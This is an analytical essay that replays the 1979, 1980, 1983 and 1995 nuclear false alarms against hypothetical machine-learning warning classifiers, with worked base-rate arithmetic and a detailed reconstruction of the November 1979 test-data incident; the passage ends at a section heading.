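# Replaying four nuclear false alarms, 1979 to 1995, against hypothetical machine-learning warning systems

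## How missile warning works and what went wrong four times

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that alerts a government within minutes when another country launches missiles at it. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War, and Russia took over the Soviet network. In 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, these networks produced warnings or signs of attacks that were not happening. Armed forces are now considering machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer's instructions, as an aid to warning. Replaying the old alarms against such software is one way to judge what it would change.

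An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies for about 30 minutes, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators on the alarms of June 1980. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can arrive sooner because it is fired from closer in. The time left for a decision depends on which sensor detects the launch. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives 25 to 30 minutes of warning for infrared satellites, about 15 for the older long-range radars, and three to seven for a system used to detect submarine launches off the American coast.

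### From sensor to commander

The warning chain is the path a warning takes from a sensor to a processing computer, then over a message link to a display, where a duty officer reads it and alerts a commander. The American chain of about 1980 is the best documented.

Infrared satellites give the first sign of a launch because they can detect the heat of a burning rocket motor from orbit. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the American ones work. Each Defense Support Program satellite carries a line of roughly 6,000 detector elements, which sweeps across the image of the earth every ten seconds. Processors on board remove most of the natural background and send only about half a percent of the data to the ground. Computers compare the infrared patterns in that data with those of earlier Soviet launches, but Hart and Goldwater note that other things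 in the atmosphere and on the earth's surface can produce similar readings.

Soviet designers dealt with this background differently. Their Oko satellites (Russian for "eye") watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the earth, so that a rising missile stood out against black space and less sunlight reflected off clouds reached the detector.

Radars come second. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo from a solid object, which gives the object's position and, over several echoes, its speed and course. It can detect an object only once the object has climbed above the horizon. In 1980 the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) covered ICBMs, and a newer radar type, PAVE PAWS, covered missiles launched from submarines off the east and west coasts.

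Missile warning uses both satellites and radars because they measure different physical things, and the accidents that cause false readings in one mostly don't affect the other. Sunlight on a cloud can look like exhaust to a satellite, but the cloud contains no solid body for a radar to track. In 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and a report of a missile attack followed, but the moon produces no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect. The American military calls this arrangement "dual phenomenology". Hart and Goldwater called it a fundamental design feature and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data. A second sensor of a different type provides independent confirmation, as long as the officer who needs it can see its data.

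American warning sensors sent all their data to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command with its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, reported 84 computers there, running more than 10 million software instructions. One group of computers turned sensor data into a picture of an attack. Another put the results into messages and sent them out. GAO considered this second group the most critical element because every communication passed through it. The resulting attack message gave the number and type of incoming missiles.

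Three other command posts received these messages: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS also sent their data directly to these posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one computed from the sensor data and one from NORAD. The other radars reported only to NORAD, so the officer had only NORAD's version of their data.

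Less is publicly known about the Soviet and Russian warning chain. Forden and colleagues say that Oko satellites sent essentially all their raw data to the ground for processing. They also think that radar sites raised automatic alarms and then notified commanders in Moscow and elsewhere.

### The three American conferences

When American officers saw any sign of a threat, or data they could not explain, the four command posts opened a formal conference, which had three levels.

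A *missile display conference* connected the duty officers and lasted until the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, many of them prompted by natural infrared sources or changes in a sensor's position, and another 78 that officers called to evaluate a possible threat. In the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 called to evaluate a possible threat.

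If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off first steps to protect the forces. The senators listed four of these for 1979 and 1980. In October 1979 a radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and in March 1980 the Soviet Union had fired four missiles in a training exercise, one of them on a course that seemed to point at the United States. The conferences of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 had no object behind them at all. (GAO lists a further one on 6 June 1980, which does not appear in the senators' count.)

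The highest level, the *missile attack conference*, would have brought in the President, but nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported in October 1980.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. GAO attributed it to test data that had got into the live warning computers. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack during a test of the computers had inexplicably crossed into the regular display. This corrects a popular account, repeated by Forden and colleagues, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The satellites had detected no launches, so the error entered at the processing computer.

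On 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two SLBMs heading for the United States, then 200. False counts appeared again on 6 June, and there had been a minor alarm on 28 May. Hart and Goldwater traced the June alarms to a failed chip in the equipment that converted NORAD's finished analysis into outgoing messages. The chip randomly wrote the digit 2 into missile counts that should have read zero. The sensors and analysis computers were working properly.

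The next alarm was Soviet, and RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news item, dates it to 26 September 1983. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that the warning system reported five American ICBMs after its satellites picked up sunlight on clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the report to be false. In this case, the error arose at the sensor, which detected real light that did not come from a missile.

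On 25 January 1995 Russian radars picked up a rocket rising from an island off the coast of Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. To radars of limited resolution, its speed and altitude resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The radars had measured a real object, but people or programs misidentified it. Forden and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this from physics and public data because Russia had released no official details.

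| Date | Warning system | What it indicated | What had happened | Where the error entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | American | Mass missile attack | Test data reached the live computers | Processing computer |
| 28 May, 3 and 6 June 1980 | American | Changing numbers of missiles | A chip failed | Outgoing message link |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet | Five ICBMs | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Sensor |
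| 25 January 1995 | Russian | A rocket resembling a Trident | Scientists launched a research rocket | Interpretation of a real object |

The last two rows of the table are more alike than they look, since in both cases a sensor detected something real that was then mislabeled. They differ in whether a second sensor would have helped expose the mistake. In 1983, a radar would have found nothing where the Soviet satellites reported missiles, but in 1995, a satellite with a view of the Norwegian Sea would have detected a rocket's hot exhaust and seemed to confirm the alarm.

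### What a classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as "launch" or "no launch". Warning computers did this long before machine learning. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the computers at the Russian radars were programmed to raise an alarm when a track showed certain features, such as a discarded rocket stage trailing at a certain distance. A person writes the criteria for a rule-based system like this, so other people can look them up after a strange result.

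A learned classifier gets its criteria from labelled examples. Engineers collect recordings of past events and label each one with what it turned out to be, such as a missile, an aircraft or a satellite coming down. The program combines the measurements in a recording using adjustable numbers called weights, which start at arbitrary values and give useless answers. During training, the program works through the examples in batches, and after each batch a procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the answers closer to the labels. After many repetitions, the answers mostly match the labels. Engineers then test the program on labelled examples they kept out of the training, because a program that had merely memorised its training examples would pass any test made up of them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a similar machine-learning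 system that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, altitude and shape to judge whether it is probably a missile.

In a learned system, the criteria are spread over thousands or millions of weights, so nobody can look them up. Messmer treats this as the central difference between rule-based systems and neural networks, the most common kind of learned classifier today.

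The classifier usually attaches a probability, called its confidence, to its answer, for example "launch, 0.93". Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 90% are right 90% of the time, which engineers can check only by counting over many cases. A classifier that is calibrated on familiar kinds of event may not be calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

Two further numbers describe how well a classifier does over a whole set of events:

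- detection rate = real attacks reported ÷ all real attacks
- false-alarm rate = harmless events reported as attacks ÷ all harmless events

Adjusting a classifier to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more attacks. Suppose that engineers test a classifier on 20 simulated attacks and 1,000 harmless events, and that it reports an attack whenever its confidence in "launch" exceeds 0.5. It reports 19 of the attacks and 30 of the harmless events, a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. To reduce the false alarms, the engineers raise the threshold to 0.9. The classifier now reports only 5 of the harmless events (0.5%), but it also reports only 16 of the attacks (80%). Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect, so reducing both kinds of error requires better data or a better classifier.

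None of this is unique to machine learning. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without burdening the system with irrelevant detections, and called this balance "a continuing problem". The Soviet designers accepted later detection in exchange for fewer false alarms. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellites' grazing view and the choice of infrared wavelengths hid roughly the first minute of a missile's flight, in the lower atmosphere.

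### What analysts expect of learned systems

Some analysts expect machine learning to make warning both faster and more accurate. Messmer argues that it can find patterns more quickly than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, accept that this gain is possible. Agahi adds that software could compare a suspected launch with known missile signatures and combine the result with other sensor and intelligence data. It could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment, a use she finds especially promising because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. However, the technical failures in 1979 and 1980 occurred in later parts of the warning system while the sensors were working properly, so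 a check on sensor readings would not have caught them.

Other writers, and often the same ones, expect AI to bring new false alarms that are harder to question. Su and colleagues warn that greater reliance on AI may produce more false positives (alarms without an attack) and more fear of false negatives (attacks without an alarm), and that officers would be unsure what to make of an opaque system's answer in an emergency. They cite the 1983 alarm, which is a fair example of immature automation but cannot show that machine learning makes matters worse, because Oko was not a learning system. Messmer worries that the people at the end of the chain may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a wrong answer. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, adds in a paper mainly about non-nuclear uses of military AI that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards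 acting. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, among the problems that could lead to a misidentified threat.

These forecasts are about warning systems in general, which makes them hard to test. The four alarms allow a narrower question. If a learned classifier had been part of the warning chain on each of those dates, would it have rejected the alarm, missed the error because it arose in a part of the chain the classifier did not monitor, or confirmed an attack with high confidence? The answer depends on where the error entered the chain and which examples the classifier had been trained on.

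## The hypothetical systems and the rules of the replay

The replay puts three hypothetical systems into the warning chain, one at a time. For realism, their designs follow what the American armed forces have announced, tested or asked industry to build.

### Machine learning in missile warning today

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, considered machine-learning systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. An adversary could feed a neural network false data that it would misidentify with high confidence, or tamper with its training data. They expected risk-averse government offices to adopt such systems late, at least for nuclear uses.

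That forecast has held up fairly well. In a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is putting planning, intelligence analysis and office work first, although some nuclear work continues, such as work on the cybersecurity of command networks.

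The most concrete public example in missile warning is the Northrop Grumman software that Agahi described, which the US Space Force calls False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A track is a series of detections that a computer has joined into the path of one object, and it is false if there was no missile. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software compares dozens of features of each track. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. That would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. The filter would save operators a lot of work, but it is not nearly accurate enough to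 announce an attack by itself.

John Stengel, the Northrop Grumman director responsible for the software, told C4ISRNET that it marks doubtful tracks and leaves the decision to an operator. The software learns from real-world data, and engineers have to add new foreign weapons to its training as they appear. The Space Force planned to accept it into service in early 2025, but there appears to be no public confirmation that crews use it. In September 2025, Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that runs missile warning, accepted new software for processing satellite data at a base in Colorado. The announcement lists greater speed, accuracy and automation as expected benefits but doesn't mention machine learning.

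Plans for combining different sensors are more ambitious. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that merges satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, video and classified intelligence reports. Its request to industry, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. The software should issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It should also show its reasoning and where its data came from. Some alerts would go to an analyst, and others could feed "automated workflows". The request covers space and missile threats in general, and nuclear warning is only one possible use. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the software in missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly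 which targets to use scarce interceptors on. It also reports that Northrop Grumman has teamed up with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI, to work in that field.

### The three designs

| System | What it reads | What it outputs | Place in the warning chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sensor detector | The data of one satellite or radar | "Launch" or "no launch" for each track, with a confidence | Directly behind the sensor, before a computer counts missiles |
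| Fusion classifier | All sensor feeds together | "Attack" or "no attack", with a confidence and the number and type of missiles | In the processing computer, before it writes the attack message |
| Language-model assessor | Sensor feeds, attack messages and background reports | A written assessment with a probability of attack | At the command post, beside the duty officer |

The single-sensor detector is close to the Northrop Grumman filter. With satellite data, it tracks the position and brightness of a hot spot from one sweep to the next. With radar data, it tracks distance, speed and course. The satellite version has only a few minutes of data to work with. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes that a long-range missile's engines burn for three minutes, and cites an industry estimate of about five minutes for the powered phase and early ascent together. A satellite that sweeps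 the earth every ten seconds would see a three-minute burn at most 18 times.

Countries often test missiles, so a launch isn't necessarily an attack. But the replay counts a false "launch" on a threatening course as reporting an attack, because the next computer in the chain would add every such "launch" to its count of incoming missiles.

The fusion classifier matches what the Pentagon requested, except that it receives no intelligence reports. It receives the feeds entering the processing computer but not the messages the computer sends out. The feeds come only from sensors that existed and were working on the date of the alarm. Its designers would need to make it distinguish between a radar that detects nothing because nothing is there and one that cannot yet detect the object. Otherwise it would treat an empty radar screen in the first minutes of a real attack as evidence that there was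 no attack.

The language-model assessor is the most speculative of the three systems. A language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing and can then answer questions about documents. The assessor receives the same information as the duty officer: the sensor displays as text and tables, the attack messages, and background such as intelligence summaries and notices of planned launches. It cannot telephone a radar site or ask for new data. Agahi worries that AI lacks the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. This system can at least read about that context, but how well such models use it has to be tested by experiment.

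All three systems only advise, and an officer reads their output. This matches official policy, at least on the final decision, since Scharre and Depp note that China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The replay leaves out deliberate deception because no adversary caused any of the four alarms.

### Two training conditions

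Each system runs under two training conditions.

Engineers build the first kind of hypothetical system with today's learning methods but only data from before the alarm. This shows what a learned system could have done on that date. Data was sometimes scarce. Messmer notes that Petrov knew that Oko was new and relatively untested in 1983. A classifier for Oko would therefore have had few recordings to learn from.

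In the second condition, engineers use everything known today except the replayed event. They must also remove anything derived from it, such as simulations and written accounts, because the system might otherwise recognise an answer it had memorised. Recordings of similar events and data from the other three alarms stay in. Results under this condition are more informative about the future, because the next serious false alarm will also be missing from the training data.

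Removing an event from a language model's training data is difficult. Such models are trained on a large part of the public internet, where accounts of Petrov's decision are easy to find. A model trained on them might reject a report of five missiles because the report matched the story. The replay assumes a clean removal, which makes the procedure look more practical than it is, but the model's reasoning can't be tested fairly without that assumption.

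### Attacks that exist only in simulation

Neither condition can include a recording of a mass nuclear missile attack, because no such attack has ever happened. Engineers can train a single-sensor detector to recognise a missile using real recordings of test launches, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, but they have to simulate every positive example to train a fusion classifier to recognise an attack.

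Suppose developers train the classifier on 10,000 simulated attacks and 10,000 recordings of real harmless events. Simulated data usually differ from real data in small ways. The noise may be too even, for instance, or the simulation may leave out broken detector elements and late readings. Training makes the classifier rely on whatever separates the two labels, and these differences separate them very well. The classifier could then score close to 100% on the examples kept out of training, which have the same differences, without having learned anything about attacks. In service, it could mistake a real attack for a harmless event because the data are real, and mistake a simulation accidentally fed into the live system for an attack.

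One remedy is to simulate the harmless events as well, so that both classes have the same marks. The classifier then has to use other differences, but these are still differences between simulated attacks and simulated harmless events. A good score on test data from the same simulator means mainly that the classifier has learned the simulator, and the test cannot reveal what the simulator gets wrong. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) has this weakness because it trained a neural network on 80% of its simulated trajectory data for a fast, manoeuvring missile and tested it on the other 20%.

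Engineers who build navigation systems for spacecraft have a similar shortage of real images of satellites. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) compares two substitutes. Computer-generated images are easy to produce in large numbers, but they miss the more obscure lighting effects of space. Photographs of scale models under laboratory lamps are more realistic, but they take much more work to produce and label. Lighting effects also matter for missile warning, since one of them caused the 1983 alarm.

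Researchers who train infrared detectors on artificial images, as in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), can also use domain randomisation. They vary the simulation's lighting, backgrounds and noise so widely that real data look like one more variation. This protects only against differences that the variations cover. Drone researchers can check that coverage by filming a real drone, but nobody can do the same with a mass attack. The Defense Innovation Unit counts it in a bidder's favour if its software can use synthetic data, and also if the bidder can validate the software on "representative operational test cases", but no such cases exist for a nuclear attack.

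The harmless examples are also limited, because almost all of them come from peacetime. Messmer points out that little data from nuclear crises exists and that a system trained on other data may give wrong results in a crisis. Armies on alert move their forces, hold exercises and jam radars. Harmless events could therefore differ most from the training examples during a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most damage.

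### Outcomes and limits

A replay can end in three ways:

- **Rejected:** the system answers "no attack", and its answer corrects the alarm.
- **Missed:** the error lies where the system does not look, so the alarm stands uncorrected.
- **Confirmed:** the system reports an attack.

A correct output does not by itself count as a rejection. If a detector processing satellite data correctly outputs "no launch", but a fault further along the chain puts missiles on an officer's screen, the outcome is still "missed". "Missed" here means a missed error, which is different from a missed *attack*, where a system does not report a real attack.

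The raw sensor records are not public, so outside researchers cannot run a classifier on them. They have to infer each verdict from where the error entered, what the sensors must have recorded according to physics, and how a classifier with a given training would probably label those data. This works better for the well-documented American alarms than for the Norwegian rocket. Even the original records might not settle a case, because two neural networks that learn from the same examples but start with different weights can classify an unfamiliar input differently.

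A bigger limitation is that all four alarms were false. A program that always answered "no attack" would confirm none of them, but it would be useless because it would also miss every real attack. Judging a warning system therefore also requires its detection rate and some idea of how often real attacks occur.

### Why most alarms would be false

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It gives the chance that an alarm is true once there are figures for the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The following figures are assumptions:

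- The system judges 2,000 events a year.
- The chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and an attack counts as one event.
- The detection rate is 99%.
- The false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000.

The assumed number of events is of the right order of magnitude for rocket launches and for the routine display conferences of 1979. Russia's Space Forces detected more than 1,300 launches of missiles and space rockets in 2025 by early October, according to the Russian defence ministry (www1.ru, 2025). The US Space Force's figure of 6,500 events a month is much higher, probably because it includes weak tracks that are soon dismissed. The yearly chance of an attack is a guess, because nobody can measure it. The two performance figures are generous, since the Northrop Grumman filter was built for an easier job and still let through 20% of the false tracks in its trial.

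With these assumptions, the base rate is 0.001 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0000005, or 5 attacks in 10 million events. The theorem then gives:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0000005) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000005 + 0.0001 × 0.9999995) ≈ 0.005

In 5,000 years, the system classifies 10 million events, of which 5 are attacks. It raises alarms for practically all 5 attacks and for 1,000 harmless events. Only about 0.5% of its alarms (5 of 1,005) are real, and a false alarm occurs about every five years.

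The officer's screen could show a very different confidence for the same alarm. If engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it were perfectly calibrated on that mixture, its confidence would be about 99.99%. That figure is valid only if attacks are as common as harmless events. Engineers can correct it for the real base rate, but they would first have to agree on what that rate is.

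The base rate also changes with the political situation. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack within the week is 1%. If the system judges about 38 events that week, an alarm is true about 72% of the time, even though the classifier and the sensor data have not changed. A fixed correction suited to either peacetime or a crisis would be badly wrong in the other.

In ordinary times, an alarm is as likely to be true as false only if false alarms are as rare as real attacks, which means one every 1,000 years. With 2,000 events a year, this requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2 million events, or 1/200 of the assumed rate.

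Nobody could demonstrate such a rate by observation. If the true false-alarm rate is *q*, the chance of getting through *n* harmless events without a false alarm is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *q*, engineers need a run without false alarms long enough to reduce this chance to 5%, which takes about 3 ÷ *q* events. For a rate of 5 in 10 million, that is 6 million events, or 3,000 years.

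Counting more events per year doesn't shorten the test. At the Space Force's rate of 78,000 a year, engineers would collect the 6 million they need in 77 years. But each event would be 39 times less likely to be an attack, so the permitted false-alarm rate would also be 39 times lower, and the test would still take 3,000 years. Simulation could supply enough events, but the proof would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

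The same arithmetic applies to the claim that the Northrop Grumman filter discarded no real events. If the tracks in the trial had the same mixture as the Space Force's daily traffic, only about 83 in 100,000 were real. A filter that lost none of 83 real events could still have a true discard rate of up to 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The trial was a sensible first step, but it can't show that the filter would reliably keep the rare event that matters most.

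### What a stricter threshold costs

To put numbers on the attacks missed at a stricter threshold, assume that the classifier gives every event a score, and that the scores of harmless events and of attacks follow two bell curves of equal width. A detection rate of 99% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 means that the peaks of the curves lie about six standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold then has the following effects:

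| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Chance that an alarm is true | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 5% | 50 years |
| 5 in 10 million | 88% | 47% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 67% | 97% | 50,000 years |

If an alarm has roughly even odds of being real, the system misses one attack in eight. If the officers want to be 97% sure that an alarm is real, it misses one in three, which no government that relies on warning would accept. A real classifier would probably do worse, because bell curves thin out very quickly at the edges, while a few harmless real-world events closely resemble a launch.

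Some designers fix the false-alarm rate first and accept the detection rate that follows, a method called the Neyman–Pearson criterion. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) applies it to a proposed infrared satellite in a high orbit, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million. In that calculation, the signal from an ICBM's exhaust would be about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's noise, so detection would be practically certain. The signal from the hot skin of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, would be only 7.8 times as strong as the noise, but the satellite would still detect it 99.89% of the time.

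These figures look far better than the ones in the table, but they are for an easier task, distinguishing a heat source from the sensor's own random noise. Sunlight reflected off a cloud is a real source of infrared light, so a strict threshold against noise does not protect against it. Repeated looks may not help either, because the cloud may still be reflecting sunlight at the next sweep.

A second sensor helps much more. Suppose officers treat an alarm as real only if a satellite and a radar both report an attack, each with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm together only once in 100 million events. The pair still detects 98% of attacks, and about 98% of its alarms are real. A single classifier would have to miss a third of all attacks to come close. Testing also becomes feasible, because 30,000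 events without a false alarm, or 15 years' worth, are enough to demonstrate each sensor's false-alarm rate.

The second opinion takes time, since the radar has to wait for the missile to rise above the horizon. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a mathematical study of when analysts should alert their leaders, treats timing as part of the same decision, which has to balance false alerts against missed ones and allow for the lead time that response plans need. The calculation also depends entirely on the two sensors' errors being independent, which is harder to demonstrate than either sensor's error rate. A research rocket, for example, can mislead both sensors at once. If a computer that handles data from both is faulty, their agreement on the officer's screen does not confirm a missile launch.

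## Test data taken for an attack in November 1979

The Air Force began upgrading NORAD's warning computers in 1968 and was still not finished in 1979. It had wanted the new system, called 427M, in operation by 1976, but according to GAO the date had slipped to November 1981. Meanwhile, programmers were testing new software on the same computers that crews used to watch for real missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer but there had been no money for one, according to the National Security Archive's summary of the briefing.

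### The test and the tape

According to Smith's undated Air Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, engineers planned to test new attack-warning software by running a simulated world war on an off-line backup system, but the testers ran it on the operational system instead. The simulation contained hundreds of artificial launch messages that appeared to come from both radars and satellites.

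The investigators were less sure how the test data had entered the live warning system. Lieutenant General James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force Chief of Staff after four months of analysis by a review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents. The board concentrated on a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but the last test, on 14 February 1980, again failed to reproduce the fault. Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

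His letter deserves more weight than Smith's article. Smith also claims that the command centres notified the President and that the Soviet Union detected the American alert and raised its own, but the declassified papers describe no call to the President, and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed anything before the American press reported the alarm.

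*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) and *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* (Forden) both repeat the popular story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The story goes back to Pentagon briefings for reporters in November 1979. It may be partly true, since the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a secret cable to NATO, mentions a "test tape" and says that NORAD sent out part of a recorded test scenario by mistake. A recording was probably involved, but it belonged to a software test, and Hartinger's letter does not mention anyone loading the wrong one. The difference matters for prevention because better labels might stop a technician from picking up the wrong tape but wouldn't stop data from leaking between connected computers.

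### What the command posts saw

The fullest official account is a top-secret memorandum to President Carter from Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser 12 days after the event (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that the test scenario had entered NORAD's missile warning display, and that the system had automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and started the procedures for a mass attack, while an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

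Officers at SAC and the Pentagon found anomalies in less than a minute because they also received data directly from the sensors. Inconsistencies appeared at NORAD after about a minute. The infrared satellites and their data links were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches to match the display. The radars were also working and detected no submarine-launched missiles. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference concluded that the threat was false.

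A later collection from the National Security Archive reports that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, which is compatible with Brown's number if his covers only submarine-launched missiles. The collection and the Air Force Historical Foundation both give eight minutes for NORAD's assessment, and the Foundation adds that the test data ran for three minutes. Brown's upper limit for the conference's verdict is six minutes, but these times may all be right, because eight minutes may be the time until NORAD formally stated its confidence that there was no attack.

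Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., but UPI (2019) puts it at 3 a.m. The 3 a.m. time also appears in a well-known story in which an aide's call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with news of 2,200 missiles. Kimball (2019) dates that call to 3 June 1980, which seems more likely than November because Hart and Goldwater timed the start of the June alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

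Ten fighters took off on 9 November, as did the President's airborne command post, without him on board. Forden says the underground launch centres of the Minuteman ICBMs received a preliminary warning. Wright says bomber crews also went to their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, but his account dates from the time and matches the State Department cable. Bomber crews did start their engines during the June alarms, so later writers may have confused the events.

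### The replay by position

A classifier's output for this alarm depends mostly on where it gets its data. The table also includes a classifier that, unlike the three hypothetical systems, receives only NORAD's processed picture of the attack. This kind would be the easiest to add to an existing warning system because it needs no new connections to the sensors.

| System | What it would have read | Verdict |
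|---|---|---|
| Single-sensor detector | Real data without launches | Missed |
| Classifier on the processed stream | The simulated attack | Confirmed |
| Fusion classifier on direct sensor feeds | Real data without launches | Rejected |
| Fusion classifier on simulated sensor messages | Matching launches from satellites and radars | Confirmed |
| Language-model assessor | The simulated attack and the real sensor displays | Probably rejected |

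The single-sensor detector would have correctly reported no launches, as the real sensors did. This would not have changed the outcome, because the simulated launches entered the warning system at a point after the detector.

The classifier on the processed stream would have done the most harm. Its attack examples have to be simulated, and in 1979 the obvious source would have been NORAD's own test scenarios. On 9 November it would have received similar data, possibly even the same scenario, and would probably have confirmed the false alarm with high confidence. More training data would not help, because a classifier built today would be trained on a wider range of simulated attacks and would probably recognise this one more easily.

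A fusion classifier connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received the same data that led the officers to dismiss the alarm. It should have rejected the alarm too, provided no missiles were in flight. Wright notes that an unrelated missile launch at the same time would have made the situation much more serious. The Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise the following March. Had those launches coincided with the false alarm, the classifier would have had to avoid treating four real missiles as confirmation of the hundreds on the display.

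Simulated sensor inputs would have reversed the result. Smith's description suggests that the test messages imitated both radars and satellites, so the two kinds of sensor would have seemed to agree. Data from the real sensors might not have corrected this, even if it arrived in the same stream. A sensor that detects nothing may send no launch messages, and a program that only adds up reports would count the simulated launches without accounting for the lack of real ones. To account for it, the program needs regular status reports from each real sensor, confirming that it is working, which area it covers and that it has detected nothing there.

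The language-model assessor would have read two contradictory displays at SAC or the Pentagon. It would probably have detected the conflict, but only an experiment could show how reliably. A notice of the test among its background reports would have made the task much easier, but the command centres do not seem to have had one. Brown's first corrective measure required that everyone concerned receive advance notice of tests.

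The declassified papers give good support for concluding that a classifier on direct feeds would have rejected the alarm, because Brown states that the real sensors were working and showed no attack. They do not establish what the fusion classifier would have done, since this replay places it inside NORAD's processing computer. GAO says that simulated data entered the NORAD Computer System, the part of 427M that received and processed warning data. Together with Smith's account, this suggests that the data entered on the input side, where the classifier would have read the simulation and confirmed the attack. Brown's reference to the display could mean that the data entered at a later stage, in which case the classifier would have read only real data and rejected the alarm. The review board's report might answer the question, but the National Security Archive was still seeking its release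 in 2012.

Direct feeds also don't protect against test data that enter at the sensor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two such cases from March 1980. On 5 March, a computer at a PAVE PAWS radar that was not yet in service treated a simulated target as real during a test. On 6 March, staff at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and simulated data went out as real. Each incident led to a missile display conference, but no forces reacted. The second test had been announced 72 hours ahead, warning lights at NORAD indicated it, and the participants were talking on an open line, so they understood the mistake at once.

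A fusion classifier would have had none of that information on 6 March. If the simulated data showed ICBM launches, the satellite feed would have indicated an attack, and radar data could not have contradicted it for the first several minutes.

### Identical data, different origin

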